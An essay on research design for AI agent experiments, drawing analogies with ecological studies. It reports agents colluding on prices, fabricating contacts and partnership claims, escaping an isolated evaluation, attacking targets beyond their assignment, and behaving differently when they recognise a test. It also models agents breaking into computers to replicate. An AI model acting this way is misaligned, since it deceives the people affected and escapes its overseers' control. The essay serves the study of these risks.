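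Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another version, in which three newer models ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor and before long was undercutting it. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the most money, $11,182, a figure that is not comparable with the $8,000 for Opus 4.6 because competitors change how much each machine can earn. Simulation is a good way to study this behaviour, since real companies that agreed on prices like this could be breaking the law.

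Reports on the real businesses in 2026 are mixed. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he did not think humans could run the office vending machine much better (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in saying so, but he also acknowledged that many requests at once overwhelm agents. In a test with about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, an agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery and refused to buy firearms. It also lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

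Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and put it in charge of two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder. A month later, a visiting journalist wrote that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Running a vending machine well was evidently not enough to show that an agent could run a shop, although the location and rent would have been a problem for a human manager too.

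### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, agents from competing companies work together on open-ended goals. Each has its own computer, internet access and email account, and they share a group chat that anyone can read online. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) covers 19 models and 16 goals from April to December 2025. The project began with four agents running two hours a day, and by 2026 it had 27 running eight hours a day.

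At first, the public could talk to the agents in the chat. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and organized an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. After the organizers closed the chat to outsiders, the agents sold merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment, and gained 98 subscribers for a blog. So they could achieve something without people advising them in the chat, though viewers of the project were often their customers and readers. It's unclear how much the advice had helped, because the goals, models and working hours also changed between the two periods.

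The Village has been most useful for finding ways that groups of agents fail. In one case, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents accepted the claim, and the group wasted more than eight hours. In another case, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and other organizations. Most of the emails contained false claims about partnerships or users. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

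Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' written reasoning to find out how often agents fabricated things on purpose. They found 64 cases, about 0.06 percent, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate information and then did so. This low rate excludes false claims made without a stated intention. As far as the reasoning showed, those included most of the worst errors in the emails.

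Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and thinks many of its failures come from memory. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its notes, and it later condenses them when they get too long. A tentative conclusion can lose its caveats in the process. Agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when the organizers told them so, they treated their own records of the search as evidence that it existed. Agents also wrote guides and histories that later agents rarely read, as one would expect from TerraLingua.

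Separate experiments and reruns under different conditions make such observations more convincing. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which agents were exposed to group discussions containing persuasive false evidence and later repeated the false claims as memories. This supports the idea that the group helped spread o3's imaginary list. The Village team also reran some goals. Agents competing to win as many computer games as possible copied each other's choice of game, but without the shared chat, each kept playing whichever game it had tried first.

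Tekofsky describes the Village as an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Each model has only one long-running copy, so a habit may come from the model or just from the notes that copy has accumulated. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly recorded its own misclicks as software faults, then blamed the software for later misclicks too. Starting ten fresh copies and comparing them would show whether this is typical of the model. By late 2025, some agents were writing that they were in a simulation or test, which could affect how they behaved.

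### Moltbook and its human owners

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post, while people watch. It opened in January 2026 and soon had far more agents than any of the experiments above. Most of the agents belong to private owners, who choose the model, write the agent's instructions and can tell it what to post. Researchers who collect the posts therefore don't know which models wrote most of them or how much people contributed.

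*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for one month. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and their later posts drifted from the personality described in their profiles. They also objected when others broke a community's customs. Hostile early comments led to more conflict in the replies, but the agents usually stopped responding rather than continue a quarrel.

Other studies found much less social life. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that when one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented back. Such exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks. About 86 percent of first contacts came from an agent seeing a new post in its feed. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents may either be producing a superficial imitation of human posting or have social behaviour that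 looks very different from ours.

These findings are compatible because an agent can react to upvotes without forming a relationship with another agent. Even some similarities to human networks may mean little. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites work showing that, as on human platforms, a few posts and accounts get most of the attention, with the top 10 percent of posts receiving almost 97 percent of the upvotes. Many processes produce lopsided distributions like this, including a feed that shows popular posts to more agents.

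Separating the agents' behaviour from their owners' is harder. *The Moltbook Illusion* uses the timing of posts to attempt this, because software typically wakes an autonomous agent on a regular schedule, whereas a person prompts it at irregular times. The paper measures irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts at intervals of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes scores about 0.02. One with intervals of 5, 120, 10 and 45 minutes scores about 1.0, which suggests that a person is involved.

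A service interruption let the researchers check this method. The platform reset the agents' login credentials, so each owner had to reconnect their agent. If irregular accounts had attentive owners, they should have returned sooner than regular ones, whose owners might not notice the problem for days. The reset did affect the two groups differently. The researchers concluded that the posts about agents becoming conscious, which had attracted a lot of attention, came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

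This is good evidence that people were paying attention to the irregular accounts, but weaker evidence about who thought of the content. An owner can tell an agent once to write about consciousness and then leave it on a regular schedule, or prompt it at odd times without suggesting a topic. *MoltNet*'s finding about upvotes has a similar problem. Agents may post more after a popular post because the upvotes affect the model's output, or because a pleased owner tells the agent to keep going. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to see the owners' instructions or run their own agents on the platform with instructions they controlled.

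Even an account's posts may not come from its agent or its owner. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the network, cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed database, *Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*. Meta bought the platform in March, so studies based on the first few weeks may not describe how agents behave there now.

### Settings that were only partly open or closed

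Few of these experiments were completely closed or completely open. Vending-Bench lets its agents search the live web for products and wholesalers, so two runs a year apart may get different information. Project Vend had real customers, but in the first phase its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. In another Andon Labs deployment, a customer pretended to have a million dollars, and the agent drafted an email on the customer's behalf asking MIT to license its algorithms. A human reviewer stopped the email, so the experiment showed that the agent would write it but not what would have happened next.

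A test can also be less closed than its designers intend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation had reached a real company's systems. The barrier failed, as it did in Lake 226 when the curtain leaked. Researchers who assume that a simulated world is closed may misjudge what influenced the agents and whom the agents could harm.

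## Which ecological lessons carry over to agent experiments

Like a flask experiment, a simulated agent world can be too small, run too briefly or leave out something important. The lake and forest experiments therefore suggest where to look for errors in a simulation, but they can't show that any particular simulation is wrong.

Some AI researchers already use ecological ideas. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes groups of agents as "socio-cognitive ecologies", and *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) uses "ecosystem" for communities of agents whose goals may compete. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a mathematical model of animal populations. The lessons below about run length, missing parties and staged experiments are analogies with lakes and forests, not findings from these papers, and they need to be tested on agents.

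### More agents

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Twenty-five agents form 300 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, so 40 times as many agents form 1,665 times as many pairs. Most pairs on a real platform never meet, but anything that requires the right two agents to meet is still much more likely in a large group.

Large groups also show rare events that small ones miss. Suppose an agent does something harmful once per million agent-days, where one agent running for one day is an agent-day. If every agent-day carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of seeing at least one event in *m* agent-days is

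1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

| Agents | Days | Agent-days | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 3,000,000 | 95% |

The first row matches the size of the simulated town in *Generative Agents*. If 50 agent-days pass without a harmful event, a researcher can be 95 percent confident only that such events happen less often than about once every 17 agent-days.

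The calculation can be wrong in either direction because interacting agents are not independent. If agents copy each other, events may come in bursts. With the same average rate but bursts of 100, the chance of seeing any event in the last row falls from 95 percent to 3 percent, but any burst that does occur contains 100 events. An event may also need two agents. If it happens once per million pair-days, 25 agents have a 0.06 percent chance of showing it in two days, and 1,000 agents have a 63 percent chance, compared with the 0.2 percent that the per-agent formula would give.

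Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast some events too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they estimated the probability of a harmful output, which can be above zero even when the first answer is harmless. They then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank by a third, and they assumed it would shrink by a third again with the next tenfold increase in prompts. That gives about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2 percent, for the riskiest of 10,000.

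Of one study's misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive, but the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. It also treats prompts separately, so it doesn't cover agents that influence each other.

### A threshold that small groups cannot show

Crawley and Tanaka's model does include such influence. They start from the Allee effect, named after an ecologist who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In the strong form of the effect, a population below a certain size dies out and a larger one grows.

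They apply this to agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. In each round, a population of *N* agents loses a fraction *μ* of its members. If the break-in succeeds, the population adds *κ* new agents per existing one. It grows when the probability of success is above *μ*/*κ*. If agents work alone, that probability is the same in a group of any size. If they work together, the model gives

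*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁₆) × (*N*/16)^(−*β*)

Here *p*₁₆ is the probability for a group of 16, and *β* measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20 percent, and *β* is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, but a population above about 463 would grow, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

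Crawley and Tanaka say that the model is not meant to make precise predictions, and its threshold is extremely sensitive to *β*. Doubling *β* lowers the threshold from 463 to about 86, and halving *β* raises it to about 13,400. The model also assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one and does not run out of computers to take over. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that either assumption could fail.

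It would be hard to measure *β* by comparing groups of similar size. In the example, success rises only from 10 percent with 16 agents to 12.2 percent with 32, and an experimenter would need about 3,300 runs at each size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take about 270 runs at each size. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16.

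### What counts as a repeat

A thousand agents that share a chat count as one replicate, just as a thousand water samples from one lake do. If a false rumour spreads through the chat, counting each agent that repeats it as separate evidence would be pseudoreplication. The researcher needs to run several separate groups of agents, each with its own chat.

Even when an experiment runs many worlds, they can all share a peculiarity, such as the format in which the agents are described. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They wrote the same description of an agent's character as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only the format moved one model's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another's by 1 point.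 They ran each version 30 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This resembles the cattle tanks in Michigan, where similar experiments in different years had opposite results. A researcher who ran only the paragraph 1,000 times would get a very precise answer, but only about that paragraph. Ye and colleagues recommend matching the checks to the claim, with modest checks for a simulation that only suggests ideas and the strictest for one that guides policy.

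### Slow processes

Agent systems may also have slow processes, like the build-up of nitrogen in Lake 227. *Conversable Complexity* notes that the underlying models often stay largely unchanged while the conventions, incentives and accumulated knowledge around them evolve.

| Slow process | How it could change a result | Whether a simulation can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated memory | an early error becomes a fact in an agent's notes | yes, by running more steps per day |
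| Reputation | buyers learn to avoid a dishonest seller | yes, if the agents keep records of each other |
| Shared conventions | new agents copy the habits of old ones | yes |
| Human adaptation | customers learn to trick an agent, or get bored of trying | no |

The lake formula suggests a rule for how long to run an experiment. A process that adjusts exponentially completes 95 percent of its change in three time constants. The run should therefore last at least

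delay + 3*T*

where *T* is the time constant of the slowest process that matters to the question, and the delay is how long that process takes to begin. If a convention needs 10 days to appear and then spreads with a time constant of 20 days, the run should last 70 days. If customers adapt with a time constant of six months, it should last a year and a half. A University of British Columbia page on model systems gives ecologists similar advice, which is to ask whether they can observe the process at the scale and over the time they have available.

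Researchers often won't know *T* or the delay beforehand, so in agent experiments they should measure what accumulates as well as the final outcome. At Hubbard Brook, the soil apparently began losing nitrogen years before the loss was visible in the stream. In a simulated shop, researchers could count the errors in the agent's notes every week instead of waiting for profits to fall.

The rule is hard to follow because companies keep replacing their models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) puts AI generations at 25 to 120 per human generation. If a human generation is 30 years, an AI generation lasts 3 to 14 months, so an 18-month experiment would outlast one to six generations. Keeping the old model throughout makes the experiment cleaner, but few people may still use it by the end.

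However, some slow processes can outlast the models, as the nitrogen in Lake 227 outlasted the algae. A new model may inherit its predecessor's notes, reputation and customers. A researcher studying these should probably upgrade the model during the experiment, as a company would, in both the experimental and reference groups at the same time.

### Who is missing

Removing predators from pitcher plants changed how dispersal affected the number of species. Leaving people or other agents out of a simulation could also change the conclusion drawn from it.

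| Missing party | Conclusions that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Adversaries | whether an agent keeps its money and follows its rules when people try to trick it |
| Bystanders | how much harm an agent does to people who never chose to deal with it |
| Regulators and courts | whether an illegal strategy, such as fixing prices, still pays |
| Other firms' agents | whether agents still cooperate when they run on different models and have competing owners |
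| Helpful staff and customers | whether a small mistake grows or someone corrects it |

An agent can look better or worse when an experiment leaves out a party it would normally deal with. In Vending-Bench, for example, the simulated customers could not talk the agent into discounts or correct its mistakes.

An experiment can leave out parties that don't affect its conclusion. Testing whether an agent can keep accurate accounts probably doesn't require a regulator in the simulation, but testing whether price-fixing is profitable does. Adding a simulated regulator would help, but the experimenter would have to decide how often it inspects and how much it fines, and the result may depend mostly on those choices.

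### Worlds that researchers can copy and reset

A simulation can show what would have happened without a treatment much more clearly than any reference lake can. A researcher can run a world for 20 days, make two identical copies of it, and introduce a rumour into only one. No unusual weather or unnoticed disease can affect just one copy. Language models usually produce somewhat different text each time, so she still needs many pairs of copies, and she should take them from several 20-day runs.

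Researchers can also use simulations to repeat events that happened only once. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulated social network in which Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati showed 20,000 agents messages based on those in a 2010 Facebook experiment. Shirani says, "The 2010 election happens only once." Ecologists have no equivalent method. Being able to run many similar worlds removes much of the old conflict between scale and replication, although large simulations still cost more to repeat than small ones.

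The advantage applies only if the agents' world is closed, because a researcher can restore the agents' notes but not the live web pages they read.

### Agents that recognise a test

The analogy with lakes is weakest on whether subjects can recognise the experiment. Unlike a trout, a language model may infer from its input that it is being tested and change its behaviour to suit the experimenter.

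*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

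These models could recognize a test when asked, but they might not notice one unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence on this from an experiment that repeated 54,218 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. The simulation was fairly convincing: when another model had to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. Even so, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original records. The original records came from a mixture of models, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable.

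In tests of Astra by the evaluation company Apollo Research, the figure was 41.1 percent, and 50.6 percent at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies. Counting written remarks may miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished tests from ordinary prompts, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of this distinction.

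It is harder to say how recognising a test changes behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, in which all six models respected warnings less well in a test than in roughly matching real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models will behave better in tests. Success also depended on what a model thought the test was for. It was 61.3 percent in runs where the model guessed correctly, and 22.8 percent where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

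Results differ on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts from 34 percent to 7 percent, but cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic reported that test awareness influenced a choice in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, but did not say whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

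An experimenter can't correct for test recognition by a fixed amount, because a simulation that seemed real to one model may be obvious to the next. The area of a tank's wall, by contrast, stays the same when new fish arrive. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) offers a proof that overall test scores alone cannot reveal the gap between behaviour in tests and in use, so researchers have to measure behaviour in both settings.

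Results from a simulation can still be relevant when the agent recognises that it is in one. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests, where it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat real systems. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their instructions.

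### People who did not volunteer

Open platforms avoid some of these problems, but they expose people to the experiment. Agents in the AI Village, for example, emailed false claims to charities that had not agreed to take part. An ecologist can work in a lake that is closed to fishing, like Lake 658, but nobody can close a social network in the same way.

An experimenter can reduce the risk by recruiting volunteers, limiting how much an agent can spend, and having someone approve any message to an outsider. Each precaution also makes the platform less open, as when a reviewer stopped the email to MIT, but the reduction in risk is usually worth it.

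As with pollutants in lakes, an open experiment is easiest to justify when companies already use the same agents on the public. It is much harder to justify when the agents have a new ability that could cause serious harm. In that case, researchers should first learn as much as they can in closed worlds.

### Simulations as tests of mechanism

Simulations are most convincing for testing whether a mechanism can produce an outcome. A researcher can remove a suspected cause, as the AI Village team did when it reran a goal without the shared chat, and can repeat the run many times. Ecologists defended flask experiments on the same grounds, and the argument is stronger for agents because an experimenter can remove one part of a simulation without disturbing the rest.

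Researchers still need to check the part of a simulation that their conclusions depend on. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that many social media simulations are meant to test how an algorithm affects users, but their designers often check only whether the posts look real. A simulation could pass that check even if its agents responded to the algorithm quite differently from people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) similarly calls for evidence about the agents, the mechanisms and the overall outcomes, beyond plausible conversation.

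This problem is less serious when the subject is AI agents themselves. The same model can run a simulated shop and a real one, so only the model's surroundings are artificial in the simulation. In a simulated election, models also stand in for the voters, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) summarizes research suggesting that language-model agents vary too little and lack people's ability to learn independently. Simulations are therefore likely to predict what agents do better than how people respond to them.

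### A staged experiment

Bottles and lakes differ in size, duration and contents all at once, so ecologists argued for a long time about which difference mattered. Researchers who study agents could avoid this problem by changing one factor at a time. For example, to test whether false claims spread further when agents share their notes, they could give one agent in each world a false claim and later count how many agents repeat it as fact. Agents would share notes in half the worlds and keep them private in the other half, which would be the control group.

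| Stage | Agents per world | Worlds with shared and private notes | Length | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 and 30 | 10 weeks | wording of the instructions |
| 2 | 100 | 10 and 10 | 10 weeks | size |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5 and 5 | 10 weeks | size again |
| 4 | 100 | 5 and 5 | 1 year | duration |
| 5 | 100, working with volunteers | 5 and 5 | 10 weeks | people |

The model, the tools and the number of steps each agent takes per week should stay the same throughout. Then, if the result changes at stage 3, the likely reason is size, and if it first changes at stage 5, the likely reason is the volunteers. The numbers are only an illustration, and five worlds per group would be too few to detect a small effect.

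Before each stage after the first, the researchers should publish a prediction, for example, that 20 to 40 percent of agents in the worlds with shared notes will repeat the claim by week 10. Otherwise, they could explain almost any result afterwards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a related procedure in which a simulation has to reproduce known experimental findings before it makes new predictions.

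Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop. They should end a run immediately if an agent reaches a system or contacts a person outside the experiment. If a prediction fails, they should return to smaller worlds and find out why before adding more agents. They should not end a run early just because the result has become statistically significant, since a fluctuating result will often cross that threshold by chance. Crawley and Tanaka independently recommend part of this design, which is for laboratories to enlarge groups of agents gradually in controlled settings and re-estimate the dangerous size for each new generation of models.

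### When simulations would be enough

If simulations are good enough to replace open trials for some kind of question, their predictions should keep coming true on open platforms. Researchers would have to say beforehand how close a prediction must be to be useful. A shop owner, for example, might accept an error of 10 percent in monthly sales. Finding no significant difference between the simulated and open results would not be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference.

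They would also need many predictions. If ten out of ten come true, the real success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It takes 29 correct predictions in a row to be confident that at least 90 percent of such predictions are right. The researchers should choose the 29 at random from a longer list, so that they don't test only the easy ones, and include several models and some long runs. If the predictions stayed accurate after a new model came out, companies could reasonably rely on simulations for that kind of question and use open trials only for occasional checks.

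Even that result would not cover rare events, since 29 trials of ordinary size would almost never include something that happens once in a million agent-days. OpenAI wants to know how its models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", according to the statement in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). It therefore uses fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other agents search for failures. A company running 100,000 agents would need that monitoring however well its simulations had predicted their average behaviour.
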